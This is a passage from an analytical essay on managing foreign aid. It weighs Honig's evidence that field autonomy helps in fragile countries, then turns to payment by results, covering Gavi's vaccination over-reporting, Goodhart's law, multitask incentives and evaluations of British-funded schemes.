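Head offices have good reasons to keep control. A hand-pump manager a day's drive from the capital could neglect the job, hire a cousin to drill or make a bad decision, and targets and reports make all of these harder to hide. Control also makes staff in different places work the same way, which is useful when somebody has already found the best method.

*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2018) weighs these benefits against the drawbacks. Staff who have to meet a target may neglect whatever it leaves out. They also lose the freedom to do useful things that nobody at head office foresaw, and so lose the reason to look for them.

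That last point comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever decides in practice. A boss who often overrules an employee gives him little reason to learn anything, so to encourage initiative the boss has to give up some control, even though the employee may want something different.

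Suppose the hand-pump manager could spend ten days finding out which families are feuding and would refuse to share a pump. If he could then move a few pumps, he would save 30 days of settling disputes later. If head office approves only one such request in five, he can expect to save six days for ten days of work, so he doesn't investigate. If it approves four in five, he can expect to save 24 days, so he does. The strict head office therefore loses even the changes it would have approved. One USAID official told Honig that very few of her colleagues learned much about life beyond the embassy walls, because they had no way to use what they learned.

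Much of what field staff know is "soft information", which the economist Jeremy Stein defined as information that "cannot be directly verified by anyone other than the agent who produces it". The arsenic in the hand-pump district was hard information, because a second laboratory could test the water. If the manager senses at a village meeting that the chief's promise of a site won't last, he can send the capital only his opinion.

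*The Power of Letting Go* (Honig, 2019) gives an example from East Timor. Honig was riding down a mountain in a monsoon on the back of his colleague Vicente Brito's motorcycle, and wanted to stop for the night. Brito had grown up a few kilometres away and said he knew the road. Honig was the boss, but he let Brito drive on, and they got home safely. A reckless driver with good luck would also have got them home. A boss who relies on soft information often can't tell good judgment from luck, at least until he has seen many decisions.

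### Where judgment should help most

Honig expects field judgment to be most useful in unpredictable places. In his hypothetical example, an agency works with a country's youth ministry to train young people. A year later the minister falls out with the prime minister, and the next minister is likely to sideline anything her predecessor was known for. A well-informed field officer could see this coming and bring more career civil servants into the project before the minister goes. But he could not prove to head office that the minister was about to lose the post until it was too late. Fragile countries have more such surprises, and their official structures are a poorer guide to whose approval a project needs.

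Field judgment should also help where results are hard to verify. An official in the capital can confirm that a road exists, but has no figure that shows whether a country's courts have become fairer. If the agency counts trained judges instead, its staff will train judges, whether or not that is what the courts need.

Honig calls judgment a second-best strategy, to be used where its mistakes do less damage than control would. He predicts that all agencies, including those that rely on judgment, will perform worse as countries become less predictable, but that the performance of agencies with tight control will fall more.

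Agencies could avoid this loss by relaxing control where it does harm. Honig thinks many don't because they are politically insecure and need figures to show their legislatures, much as Natsios had said of USAID. *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig, 2020) adds that somebody will probably find out if an officer with too much freedom wastes money, but when a rule stops an officer from doing something useful, nothing happens and so nobody investigates. Managers who respond to the mistakes they can see will therefore keep tightening the rules.

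### The test on 9,312 projects

To test the prediction, Honig collected ratings for 9,312 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. The World Bank supplied more than a third of them. The other agencies were DFID, the European Commission, the Asian Development Bank, the Global Fund (which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria), Japan's aid agency, two German agencies and a United Nations fund for farming. Agency staff or evaluators had rated each project's overall success, and Honig converted their ratings to a six-point scale, with an average of 4.3.

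He measured unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which scores each country every year from 0 (stable) to 25 (very fragile) on security, government, economy and social development.

He measured autonomy with surveys that followed the Paris Declaration of 2005, an agreement between donors and recipient governments on making aid work better. He averaged five indicators into a score from 0 to 1. Two reflect an agency's political security: whether it can spend its money on goods from any country, and whether its spending matches its forecasts. The other three reflect its willingness to give up control: whether it uses the recipient government's accounting system, whether it uses that government's purchasing system, and whether it avoids setting up separate project offices.

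None of these indicators measures how much freedom an agency gives its own field staff. Honig assumed that an agency that trusts governments will tend to trust its staff too. As a check, he asked 28 people who dealt with many donors to what extent each agency's country office could make important decisions. These people were typically senior officials in finance ministries. Their answers correlated with his scale at 0.73, and he got similar results when he used them in place of the scale.

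In simplified notation, his regression is:

Success = β₁ × U + β₂ × (U × A) + controls + agency effects + country effects + error

Success is the rating of one project, U is the country's fragility score, and A is the agency's autonomy score. The agency effects give each agency its own starting level, because one agency's 4 may be another's 3. Some versions leave out the controls and the country effects.

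The interaction term, U × A, lets the effect of fragility depend on autonomy. In the simplest version, β₁ was −0.170 and β₂ was +0.205, so each extra point of fragility changes the predicted rating by −0.170 + 0.205 × A. For an agency with no autonomy, the predicted rating falls by 0.17 per point, and greater autonomy offsets more of that fall.

Honig compared a fairly stable country, Armenia, which scored 7 in 2014, with a fragile one, Nigeria, which scored 17. The formula gives these results for the least autonomous agency in his data, the most autonomous, and the World Bank:

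| Agency | Autonomy score | Change in rating per point of fragility | Change from Armenia to Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 0.56 | −0.055 | −0.55 |
| World Bank | 0.61 | −0.045 | −0.45 |
| DFID | 0.80 | −0.006 | −0.06 |

The Commission's predicted rating falls by over half a point, while DFID's hardly changes. The regression includes agency effects, so it compares each agency only with its own average rating. The Commission's projects in Nigeria could still have been better than DFID's.

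Half a point is about half a standard deviation, a fair-sized difference for one feature of management. But when Honig compared projects only within the same country and the same narrow sector, β₂ fell by about half, to 0.107, and was significant only at the 10% level. The simplest version of the model also explains only 10% of the variation in ratings, so project success depends mostly on other factors. *The impact of independent review on assessments of aid project effectiveness* (Wood and Howes, 2024) likewise reports that earlier studies found much more variation in success within countries than between them.

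### Trainers and resident advisers in South Africa

Honig also compared four pairs of projects in Liberia and South Africa, each pairing a USAID project with a DFID one. USAID's autonomy score was 0.36, which ranked 30th of the 33 donors he scored. In one pair, the two agencies tried to help South African municipalities manage their finances, including billing and debts. The projects were almost the same size and ran from 2003 or 2004 to 2009 or 2010.

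USAID sent trainers, who came on an agreed day, held a session on a topic such as debt management and recorded who attended. One person involved called this counting "bums on seats". The project met its targets, but some of those running it thought the training was failing. Michelle Layte, who led the work towards the end, told Honig that the team had picked its indicators because they were easy to count. A team member said that municipal staff would cite other priorities and the trainers had no authority over them.

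DFID placed advisers in the municipalities, often for two or three years. Each adviser assessed the situation, wrote a work plan and then reported on progress against it. Honig, a professor, compared this to letting students write, sit and mark their own exams. The project achieved little for the money spent in some places, but in others the advisers changed how the municipality worked. The national government used the project as a model for its own programme.

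USAID's project was less successful than DFID's but looked better on paper. USAID's records showed that the training had been delivered, while DFID's included accounts from the people its project was meant to help and reported mixed results. An official in Washington who read only the numbers would have had no reason to change course, and USAID had already used much the same model in an earlier phase.

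Honig drew on 35 interviews about this pair of projects, most of them in 2013, several years after both had ended. He had to remind people that USAID's project had existed, while everyone remembered their DFID adviser. But people would remember someone who had worked beside them for two years better than a visiting trainer, even if neither had improved the accounts.

The comparison also mixes the type of help with the way it was managed, because a resident adviser might achieve more than a day's training even if both worked to strict targets. USAID eventually placed advisers too, but had them report on countable things such as meetings held and guidelines drafted. According to Honig, one long-serving manager whose municipality had received both the training and an adviser could not remember USAID. That suggests an adviser alone was not enough, although USAID's advisers stayed only briefly.

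### How much depends on DFID

Nine agencies is a very small sample for a claim about how agencies differ. It includes only agencies that rated whole projects and whose records Honig could get, and none of the ten donors with the lowest autonomy scores. Honig suspects that insecure agencies are less willing to collect or release unflattering ratings, and he argues that leaving them out is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. But the regression contains no USAID projects, so the fall of almost a full point that its formula would predict for USAID between Armenia and Nigeria is a guess.

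The data covered thousands of projects but few agencies, so he checked whether that imbalance had produced the result. He reduced the data to nine numbers, one for each agency's gap between its ratings in more and less predictable countries. All nine agencies did worse in the less predictable countries. The more autonomous agencies still had smaller gaps, though this result fell just short of the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance.

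A harder problem is that the pattern seems to depend on DFID. Honig published a slope for each agency, showing how much its ratings fell with each point of fragility. DFID has by far the highest autonomy score of the nine agencies, and its slope is close to zero. The other eight show no clear relationship between autonomy and slope. The Asian Development Bank has the steepest fall, though its autonomy score is above the average for the nine, and the European Commission has a gentler fall than the World Bank. A positive correlation between autonomy and slope would support Honig. If each agency counts equally, the correlation is about 0.4 with DFID and about −0.1 without it.

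So the regression result could reflect something else about DFID, such as better staff or older ties to the countries where it worked. The case studies can't rule this out, because DFID is the more autonomous agency in every pair.

DFID also changed over the period, but its autonomy score stays fixed at 0.80 from 1994 to 2013. The same score covers Clare Short's department and Andrew Mitchell's, despite the results agenda that came in between. Honig let each agency's average rating vary from year to year, and the result barely changed. This accounts for an agency getting better or worse overall, but it doesn't show whether DFID lost its advantage in fragile countries as its ministers tightened control. Checking that would test the theory more directly.

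Many of the ratings came from the agencies themselves. In 2019, the Australian government began sending the ratings of completed aid projects to outside consultants, who could change them. Ratings of unfinished projects still went only through internal review. Wood and Howes found that the ratings of completed projects then fell sharply compared with the others, which suggests that staff had rated projects too generously and that internal reviewers had not corrected them.

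Staff at more independent agencies may have rated their own projects especially generously in fragile countries, which would flatten DFID's slope even if no project went better. The agency effects would not remove this bias, because they cancel only inflation that is constant within an agency. Honig also controlled for who did the rating (project staff, the agency's own evaluation office or an outside contractor), and β₂ changed only from 0.205 to 0.199. But this control adjusts for raters who were more generous on average, not for raters whose generosity grew with fragility.

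He also rated about a dozen World Bank projects himself from their archived files, without knowing their official scores. His ratings were never more than one point from the official ones. This is reassuring about the World Bank's ratings but is little evidence about DFID's.

Finally, the more autonomous agencies might have chosen easier work. Honig counted how many projects each agency had in every country, sector and year, over 950,000 combinations, and found no sign that autonomous agencies avoided sectors or countries in a way that would explain the result. These agencies could still have picked the easier projects within a sector.

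### Nigerian civil servants

Evidence from outside the aid agencies avoids the self-rating problem. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) used independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 Nigerian government projects were. They also surveyed the 63 civil service organisations responsible about how they managed their staff. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects. Those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less, by 14% according to an earlier version of the paper.

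In this country 38% of the projects never started, so the finding does not come from a place where everything ran well without supervision. But it is a correlation, and ministers may watch an organisation more closely because it is already failing to deliver.

The Nigerian result is also worse for monitoring than Honig's theory would predict. Rasul and Rogger explain in *Managing bureaucrats* that most of the projects were construction, which outsiders can inspect, so monitoring ought to have worked fairly well. They attribute the result partly to officials having several tasks at once and to badly aimed incentives. The monitoring also included superiors' personal opinions of their staff, which is quite different from sending an engineer to count boreholes. The study is therefore good evidence against the kind of monitoring Nigeria had, but weaker evidence against a simple target for finished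 wells.

### When targets work better

Control did better than field judgment in one of Honig's four pairs, the one with the most verifiable task in the more stable country. USAID and DFID were both trying to stop South African mothers from passing HIV to their babies. In his review *A new perspective on aid delivery* (Devpolicy, 2018), Richard Curtain, who had worked for several aid agencies, singled out this case from Honig's book. USAID's focus on a measured output worked very well, because antiretroviral drugs prevent transmission and staff could count the people who received them. DFID's open-ended approach failed because it didn't focus on delivering the drugs.

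For his book, Honig extended the database to about 14,000 projects and separated work that is easy to verify from work that is not. Most of the advantage of field judgment came from work that is hard to verify. In his examples, judgment had an advantage in managing farm water and running a transport system, but not in installing drip irrigation or building roads.

One project can include both kinds of work. The hand-pump agency could require its contractor to deliver 15 litres a minute at each pump and send an engineer to check. A target for the district water office, such as the number of staff trained, would tell the agency much less. It might do better to place an adviser there and let her decide what the office needs. The choice between targets and judgment also depends on how fragile the setting is. If fighting closes half the roads in the district, the manager may have to set aside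 even the pump target and act on what can be seen locally.

### Whose judgment, and who would allow it

Relying on field judgment assumes that field staff are able and want the project to succeed. *Choices, choices*, a review from the International Growth Centre, argues that agencies should therefore start by hiring better. In Zambia, adverts for community health workers that stressed career prospects drew applicants who were better qualified and no less public-spirited, and who went on to deliver health services more effectively. The review also argues that incentives can work even when the real goal is hard to measure. For instance, rewarding teachers for turning up has improved children's learning.

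The teachers' case is a fair counterexample to any simple rule against rough measures. A rough measure can help if the main problem is absence, because absent teachers can't teach, but it helps less if teachers already come to work and teach badly.

Honig (2020), in *Managing Better*, accepts that judgment fails "all the time" and that some people will abuse the trust. He replies that agencies should compare judgment with control as it works in practice, which also fails. He also thinks accountability does not have to mean counting. Lant Pritchett, in a review of the book, distinguished "accounting-based" accountability from the "account-based" kind, in which people explain and justify what they did. Honig cites Ruth Levine of the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, who judged her grant officers mainly on the quality of their reasoning and used figures from grantee surveys as one input.

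How useful an explanation is depends on how well the listener can judge it, though. Levine knew her officers and their field, but a member of a parliamentary committee can't check a resident adviser's claim that a municipality "has turned a corner", and the adviser has a strong incentive to make that claim.

An agency that wants to loosen control may still find it difficult, as DFID did with its Smart Rules. Honig thinks DFID lost much of their benefit because it had also made a named senior officer responsible for each programme, and these officers avoided risks to protect themselves. Contractors are another obstacle, since they do much of the work and need terms that a court could enforce. "It's really hard to litigate relationships," Honig said at the book's London launch, according to Green (2018) in *Book Review*.

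In an interview with Maya Gainer, Honig suggested that agencies could divide the work instead of all changing how they manage. Those that prefer control would take verifiable projects in stable countries and leave the rest to agencies that already rely on judgment. But an agency can lose its political security. In 2018, Green wondered whether DFID would stay as insulated from politics as Honig believed, and two years later DFID was no longer a separate ministry.

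The International Growth Centre review also points out that an agency that gives up its targets will struggle to prove to its funders that doing so improved its work. As a compromise, the review favors a contract that pays for a final outcome, such as what girls learn in primary school, and lets staff use their own judgment about how to achieve it. This would work only where somebody can measure the outcome well enough to base payment on it.

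## Payment by results and the gaming of targets

Under payment by results, a donor pays some or all of its money only after the recipient has reached and reported a measure of performance. The two sides agree on the measure and the price beforehand, such as $20 for each extra child vaccinated. A contract that pays for a final outcome is one form of this arrangement.

Donors pay for results in several ways. Dijkstra (2023), in *Payment by Results in Aid*, distinguishes results-based aid, in which a donor pays a national government, from results-based finance, in which the money goes to a clinic, charity, company or individual worker. In output-based aid, a company connects poor households to water or electricity and then collects a subsidy for the gap between the full cost and what those households can afford. In a development impact bond, a private investor funds the work, and the donor repays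 the investor if the work succeeds.

Britain became the keenest user of payment by results. *Payment by results in international development* (Clist, 2018) reports that by 2016 DFID was running 19 programmes that used it at least in part. They were worth £2.2 billion over several years, and DFID had tied about 30% of that money to results.

### Cash on delivery

The boldest version of payment by results is cash on delivery, which Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff developed at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. A donor would pay a government a fixed sum for each unit of an outcome, such as each extra child who finishes primary school, and an independent party would check the count. The government would decide how to achieve the outcome. The contract would keep the outcome row of the logframe and drop the rows for activities and outputs.

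Birdsall and Savedoff, as quoted by Clist, thought the method worth trying because "it creates a better relationship between funders and recipients". Their case did not rest on stronger incentives. Pritchett and two colleagues likewise expected recipients to do better once they could look for their own way to reach the goal instead of having to follow a logframe.

The 12,000 people in the hand-pump district might form 2,400 households. Raising the share that drinks clean water through the dry season from 10% to 80% would add 1,680 households. At $240 each, the agency would pay about $403,000, close to the project's original budget. The contractor would earn as much for a family that treated its water with chlorine as for one that used a pump. If he found arsenic in month 14, he could stop drilling the same day, because the contract would not require 40 pumps. But unless whoever defined "clean"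 had thought to exclude arsenic, the agency would also pay for families that drank contaminated water.

Cash on delivery also moves risk to the recipient. If a drought lowers the water table, the contractor would be excused under a logframe's assumptions column, but under this contract he has spent $400,000 and earns nothing. If the chance of such a drought is one in four, he must be paid about $533,000 for success to break even on average, and a cautious contractor would ask for more. He also has to fund the $400,000 himself up front, which a small charity may be unable to do.

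### Goodhart's law and the unpaid task

Payment by results works only if the measure remains a good guide once money depends on it. It may not, according to Goodhart's law, which comes from a point the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 about British monetary policy. Dijkstra gives the popular wording: "When a measure becomes the target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law also applies outside aid, for instance to benchmarks and prizes in AI research.

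Her example is the share of pupils who complete school. When no money depends on it, a high share is a fair sign of good teaching. Once a government is paid for raising the share, it can improve the teaching or stop making weak pupils repeat a year. Passing every pupil is much easier, and once the government does that, the share no longer shows how well schools teach.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained what happens to work that nobody pays for. In a simple version of their multitask model, a worker divides her time between two tasks, and her pay is:

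w = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here a is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of the two tasks, and b₁ and b₂ are the bonuses for them. If both tasks are equally tiring per hour, she earns more by moving hours to the task with the higher bonus per hour. When her employer cannot measure the second task, b₂ is zero, so any bonus for the first task draws time away from the second.

Suppose a nurse works 40 hours a week, spending V hours vaccinating children and S hours treating sick children. The benefit to the children is 10 × (√V + √S), so each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before. On a fixed salary, she does what is best for the children and spends 20 hours on each task, for a benefit of 89. A donor then offers a bonus for each vaccination, and she switches to 36 hours of vaccination and four of treatment. The donor will see the 80% rise in vaccination hours as a success,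 but the benefit to the children has fallen from 89 to 80.

The bonus might also persuade her to work longer. If she still gave the sick only four hours, she would have to add about 12 hours of vaccination a week before the children were as well off as at the start. But a nurse who used to work only 20 hours a week, ten on each task, produced a benefit of 63. If the bonus leads her to spend 36 hours vaccinating and four treating the sick, the children gain, even though treatment falls by six hours. A bonus is therefore safer where staff were doing little work of any kind than where they already work hard at several tasks.

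Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important task may do best to pay a flat salary. The employer could also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For example, a clinic could pay a vaccinator for each child vaccinated and keep the nurse on a salary.

### Measure, agent and principal

Paul Clist, an economist at the University of East Anglia, turned such concerns into a checklist with three headings: measure, agent and principal.

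The measure matters most. It needs a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it closely tracks what the donor cares about and still does so once payment depends on it. (A table in the preprint of his 2018 paper lists "low signal/noise ratio" as the favourable condition, but the text treats a low ratio as the danger.) The measure should also be hard to game and cheap to verify. The payment has to be large enough for the recipient to notice, but larger payments also make cheating more worthwhile, so they are safe only with a good measure.

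The agent, or recipient, should have some control over the measure, be able to bear risk, and be patient enough to wait for the reward. Its goals should also differ from the donor's, since a bonus for what it would have done anyway is wasted. The principal, or donor, must commit for long enough that experiments can produce results, and must withhold the money when the results fall short.

It is hard to meet all these conditions at once. A recipient whose goals differ from the donor's has more reason to cheat. A government has much more control over school enrolment than over how much children learn, so the measures it controls best are often the least informative. Dijkstra also describes a paradox from Clist's earlier work. Donors choose payment by results because they cannot see what recipients do, but they need to know how much work a result takes to set a sensible price.

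### Gavi's $20 a child

In 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, began offering governments cash for vaccinating more children. For the first two years, a country received a sum based on how many extra children it was expected to reach. From the third year, it earned $20 for each child above its starting figure who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments themselves produced the numbers by adding up their clinics' records.

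*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared governments' vaccination reports with household surveys. In the 51 countries that had received Gavi's results-based payments by 2006, governments had reported 13.9 million extra vaccinated children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (margin of error 5.7 to 9.2 million). At $20 per child, Gavi would have owed about $150 million for the surveyed figure, but it had paid $290 million.

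*Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a press release from the researchers' institute at the University of Washington, reports that six countries overstated their gains about fourfold and ten others more than twofold, while eight understated theirs. In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100% in official figures but close to 50% in the surveys.

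Reports and surveys also disagree in countries that receive no bonus, so a gap alone does not show that the payments caused it. Lim and colleagues therefore controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them, and found that the gap was significantly wider where Gavi was paying. Sandefur and Glassman's *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2014) studied the same scheme in Africa. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), which draws on their work, compares the paid vaccine with measles vaccine, which earned no bonus. After the payments began, governments exaggerated their coverage of the paid vaccine more than before, but their exaggeration for measles stayed the same.

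In the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the payments led 41 African countries to overstate coverage by 5%. This is far less than Lim's figures, but Gavi paid for increases in coverage, so a small overstatement could greatly inflate a payment. If coverage rises from 60% to 64% and the government reports 67%, it overstates coverage by about 5% but overstates the increase, and therefore its bill to Gavi, by three-quarters.

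The bad figures had other causes besides the payments. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) matched 71 surveys with official figures for children in the 2009 to 2013 cohorts. Official coverage exceeded survey coverage by a median of 27 percentage points for the vaccine that had earned bonuses, and by medians of 26 to 30 points for the other vaccines. Part of this gap exists because Dolan and MacNeil counted only vaccinations recorded on a child's card, and families lose cards. They also measured the size of the gap in later years, not how it changed when payments began, so their result does not contradict the measles comparison. But it suggests that much of the exaggeration came from problems that affect all vaccines, such as out-of-date population counts. The Center for Global Development likewise doubted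 that the payments explained most of the errors.

Ruth Levine, then at the Center for Global Development, had already pointed out in reply to Lim that surveys can undercount because parents do not always remember every dose. She thought the truth usually lay between the surveys and the official reports. She concluded that Gavi should keep its incentives but add better checks and perhaps penalties for persistent gaming. A second reply from the Center, *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), criticized Lim's statistical method as hard to follow. It also noted that the eight countries that had understated their gains lost money as a result, which poor record-keeping might explain but greed would not.

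The best-known studies don't show whether the bonus led to more vaccinations, because they estimate the effect of Gavi's support as a whole. Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*, compared countries just below and just above the income limit for Gavi's help, originally $1,000 per person. They found almost no effect on coverage of the older, cheaper vaccines, including the one that earned the bonus. Clist cites this as evidence that Gavi's incentives failed, but most of Gavi's money went on buying vaccines, and the comparison covers only its better-off recipients. Shastry and Tortorice (2021), in *Effective Foreign Aid*, used differences in when Gavi began to support each vaccine in each country, and found that its support raised coverage by three percentage points on average.

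Evidence about Gavi's later performance payments is more direct. An internal Gavi paper that Clist quotes found that the payments from 2014 to 2016 largely rewarded countries with coverage already above 90% for keeping it there.

### False reports, easy cases and neglected work

"Gaming" covers several kinds of behaviour, which a donor has to detect in different ways.

False reporting, or recording work that nobody did, can start far below the government that signs the contract. Sandefur and Glassman found that when African governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, the gap between official enrolment figures and survey estimates grew by roughly ten percentage points, from 2.4. The schools were misleading their own governments, so a donor that audited only the ministry's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

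Some recipients do the paid task in a way that serves no purpose. In Ghana, the government and four foreign donors rewarded districts for actions such as holding meetings and publishing accounts. Dijkstra reports that the average score rose from 45% in 2008 to 82% in 2013. Sabbi and Stroh later compared the scores of 216 districts with a separate index of local services and found a correlation of only 0.11. When they looked closely at three districts, they found that officials in one had written minutes for a meeting that never took place, and officials in another held meetings that the indicator required but that interested nobody. An inspector could catch the invented minutes but would have to accept the pointless meetings, because they fully met the condition.

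Cherry-picking means helping the people who are easiest to help. A training firm that earns a fee for each graduate in work will prefer applicants who would have found a job anyway. Every graduate it reports may be real, so the donor has to check who enrolled to detect cherry-picking. A British-funded scheme in Nepal addressed this by paying more for disadvantaged trainees, and its evaluators found no obvious sign of cherry-picking. Payment by results can also favour clinics and districts that start with an advantage. In a Tanzanian scheme, better-off clinics earned much more of the bonus money, although the gap narrowed over time.

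In the multitask model, the problem is neglect of work the donor doesn't pay for. The figures for the paid task can be accurate even when this happens, so the donor has to measure some of the unpaid work to detect it. Evaluators did this in Zimbabwe and found no decline in the unpaid health services they checked. Clist calls this particularly strong evidence, but notes that the paid services had not improved much either, so staff may have diverted little effort to them. A 2021 review of 117 health studies, which Dijkstra summarises, included seven that found harm to unpaid activities and seven that found misreporting or gaming. In Rwanda, health workers told interviewers that they sometimes had to choose between the care a patient needed and the care that earned money.

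### Eight British-funded projects

Clist applied his checklist to eight projects that DFID had paid for in full or in part. Together they cost about £1.7 billion, more than half of it for Gavi. Five of the others show how much results varied:

| Project | What the donor paid for | What evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, schools (£27.4 million) | Pupils who sat and passed a key exam | No gain they could reasonably attribute to the payments |
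| Rwanda, schools (£97.5 million) | Pupils who sat key exams; teachers proficient in English | No consistent effect on how many pupils completed school |
| Pakistan, reproductive health (£38.5 million) | Amount of health care provided | Most indicators changed about as much as in comparison areas, or did worse |
| Northern Uganda, clinics (£100.5 million) | Scores for clinical performance | 50% of the available points, against 20% in a nearby region with ordinary funding |
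| Nepal, job training (£13.5 million) | Trainees in work after three and six months | 15 to 16 percentage points more people in non-farm work |

The Ethiopian project used exam pass rates as its measure, but the exam board graded on a curve, so roughly the same share of pupils should have passed each year however much they had learned. The share then rose sharply, apparently because the board had changed its calculations, and Britain paid for the increase. In Rwanda, Britain paid for improvements in teachers' English as measured by tests, but the tests differed from year to year, and different teachers took them under different conditions. In both countries, Britain paid for a number that had little to do with learning, which could have happened without anyone cheating.

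The two successes are also weaker evidence than they look. The Ugandan clinics scored 2.5 times as high as those with ordinary funding, but the two groups were in different regions, and nobody had assigned the payment method at random. In Nepal, trainees' monthly income rose by about $12, or 72%. But the evaluators compared training with no training, so the gain may have come from the courses rather than from how Britain paid for them.

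Clist found little documented gaming apart from Gavi's over-reporting. This is some reassurance, but many of the evaluations recorded only the measure that determined payment, so they could not have detected neglect of anything else. He could also include only projects that had been evaluated. His eight projects exclude a malaria programme in Tanzania, which DFID had ended after suspicions of fraud, because it left no robust evidence.

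Clist found equally little sign of the freedom that Birdsall and Savedoff had promised. Under a British scheme for girls' education, some charities stood to lose about 10% of their money if pupils did not learn enough. These charities paid closer attention to learning but took fewer risks, and one described the threat as a "sword hanging over our heads". They still had to ask permission to change budgets and milestones, which some found slow and cumbersome. Clist also cites an early study by Honig, which found that World Bank projects with payment-by-results contracts gave recipients no more autonomy than other projects did.

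Payment by results can produce a new kind of lock-frame. Recipients need to know the price in advance, so a donor cannot easily change what it pays for after finding that it chose the wrong thing. In Afghanistan, health workers earned bonuses for treating more mothers and children, but the scheme's designers gave too little thought to whether families would come.

Advocates can reply that nobody has tested their idea. Clist agrees that none of the eight was "big" payment by results, with an excellent outcome measure, large payments, a long contract and real freedom to choose the method. The projects that worked were mostly "small", with a modest bonus aimed at a particular bottleneck in an otherwise sound project. But he considers it naive to blame donors for this. Whatever kind of aid they give, donors find it hard to commit for many years, give up control or withhold money from poor countries,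 and cash on delivery requires them to do all three at once.

### Performance pay against plain money

A clinic on performance pay usually has more money than one without it, so if it treats more patients, the cause could be the incentive or the extra money. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give other clinics a similar sum with no conditions attached.

The World Bank ran a trial like this in Cameroon. Some clinics received performance pay, some received the same extra money and supervision regardless of performance, some received only the supervision, and some carried on as before. Compared with the last group, performance pay increased vaccinations and the use of contraception, but not the number of women who gave birth in a clinic. For many of the outcomes that improved, the clinics with unconditional money did about as well.

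In a Nigerian trial, the Bank gave clinics on performance pay twice as much money as clinics with plain grants. More women gave birth in the clinics on performance pay, but those clinics did no better on most other measures. A randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo compared performance pay with fixed payments. According to Dijkstra, staff on performance pay cut their fees and worked harder to attract patients, but fewer patients came and the health of newborns got worse. Patients may have taken the lower fees as a sign of poor care. The scheme also reduced the staff's own motivation and job satisfaction.

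Larger reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2021, Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 59 studies of performance pay in poorer countries. It found that performance pay may slightly improve health compared with ordinary care. It made little or no difference to health compared with other ways of helping clinics, though most of the evidence was weak. An earlier review of 96 studies from rich and poor countries found that less rigorous designs were 24 times as likely as randomised trials to report a positive effect, so simply counting favourable studies would be misleading.

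Funding without performance conditions can work well because many clinics mainly lack supplies. In Tanzania, performance pay led more women to give birth in clinics, and a major reason was that the clinics ran out of medicines less often. Managers could spend the bonus freely, and they used it to buy medicines. An ordinary grant with the same freedom might have done as much, without the cost of checking every claim. In the Afghan scheme, verification took 23% of the budget. The scheme cost $1,241 per year of healthy life gained, above the country's $349 threshold for good value.

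### Where the method fits

Dijkstra reviewed 48 sources on payment by results, 29 of them about health. She found mixed results and little evidence on whether the benefits justified the cost. She thinks the method fits best where recipients don't already share the donor's goal and where there are few steps between the work and the result. Her main example is a private company that would not otherwise serve poor customers but can earn a subsidy by connecting them to water or electricity. Ministries of health and education usually want healthy, educated children already and mainly lack money, so Dijkstra would give them steady funding instead.

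Her reasoning follows from the theory, but the evidence for it is weakest in the sectors she recommends. World Bank completion reports found that 85% of 37 output-based projects met their objectives, compared with about 57% of 13 conventional ones. These are the Bank's own assessments, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Dijkstra found no rigorous evaluations of the schemes that pay companies, partly because similar subsidised companies are rarely available for comparison.

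The Salud Mesoamérica Initiative is a partial exception to her advice, because it paid governments for health care and most studies judged it a success. Donors and governments in Central America and southern Mexico shared the cost of better care for mothers and children in the poorest areas. A government that met its targets received a bonus it could spend freely on health. In El Salvador, preventive care for mothers and children grew by 42% in the areas with this scheme and by 20% in areas with conventional aid, both relative to areas with only national funding. The growth came from the government sending more staff and opening more clinics in places it had neglected, not from nurses and doctors becoming more productive.

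The initiative also avoided Gavi's main mistake. Independent surveyors measured the results, and the donors paid for surveys before and after the work. Governments helped choose the indicators, which changed over time.

A hand-pump contract could use the same idea on a smaller scale. The agency might pay $6,000 of the $8,000 for each borehole and pump at handover, and withhold $2,000 until an engineer found the pump still giving 15 litres a minute of safe water after two dry seasons. The contractor would have a reason to drill deep enough, and could not easily fake the flow if the engineer came unannounced. The district water office would be harder to pay this way, because a bonus for each repair, for example, would reward it for letting pumps break.

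## Whether theories of change worked better than logframes

Planners who write a theory of change explain how each step of a project should lead to the next, whereas a donor that pays by results can ignore how the project works. DFID began using theories of change formally in 2010, and within a few years most aid donors required them. Many aid workers hoped these theories would bring back the careful analysis that the logframe was meant to encourage.

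Judging whether theories of change worked better than logframes means answering four questions: whether people used them, whether they were good, whether they changed decisions, and whether programmes then did better. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. Suppose the hand-pump agency writes a theory of change to go with its logframe. The staff may never open it again. If they do use it, it may be wrong about why families keep going back to the pond. If it is right, the staff may still drill the same 40 boreholes in the same places. And if they move some boreholes because of it, the children may be no healthier.

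### Who used them, and what they meant by the term

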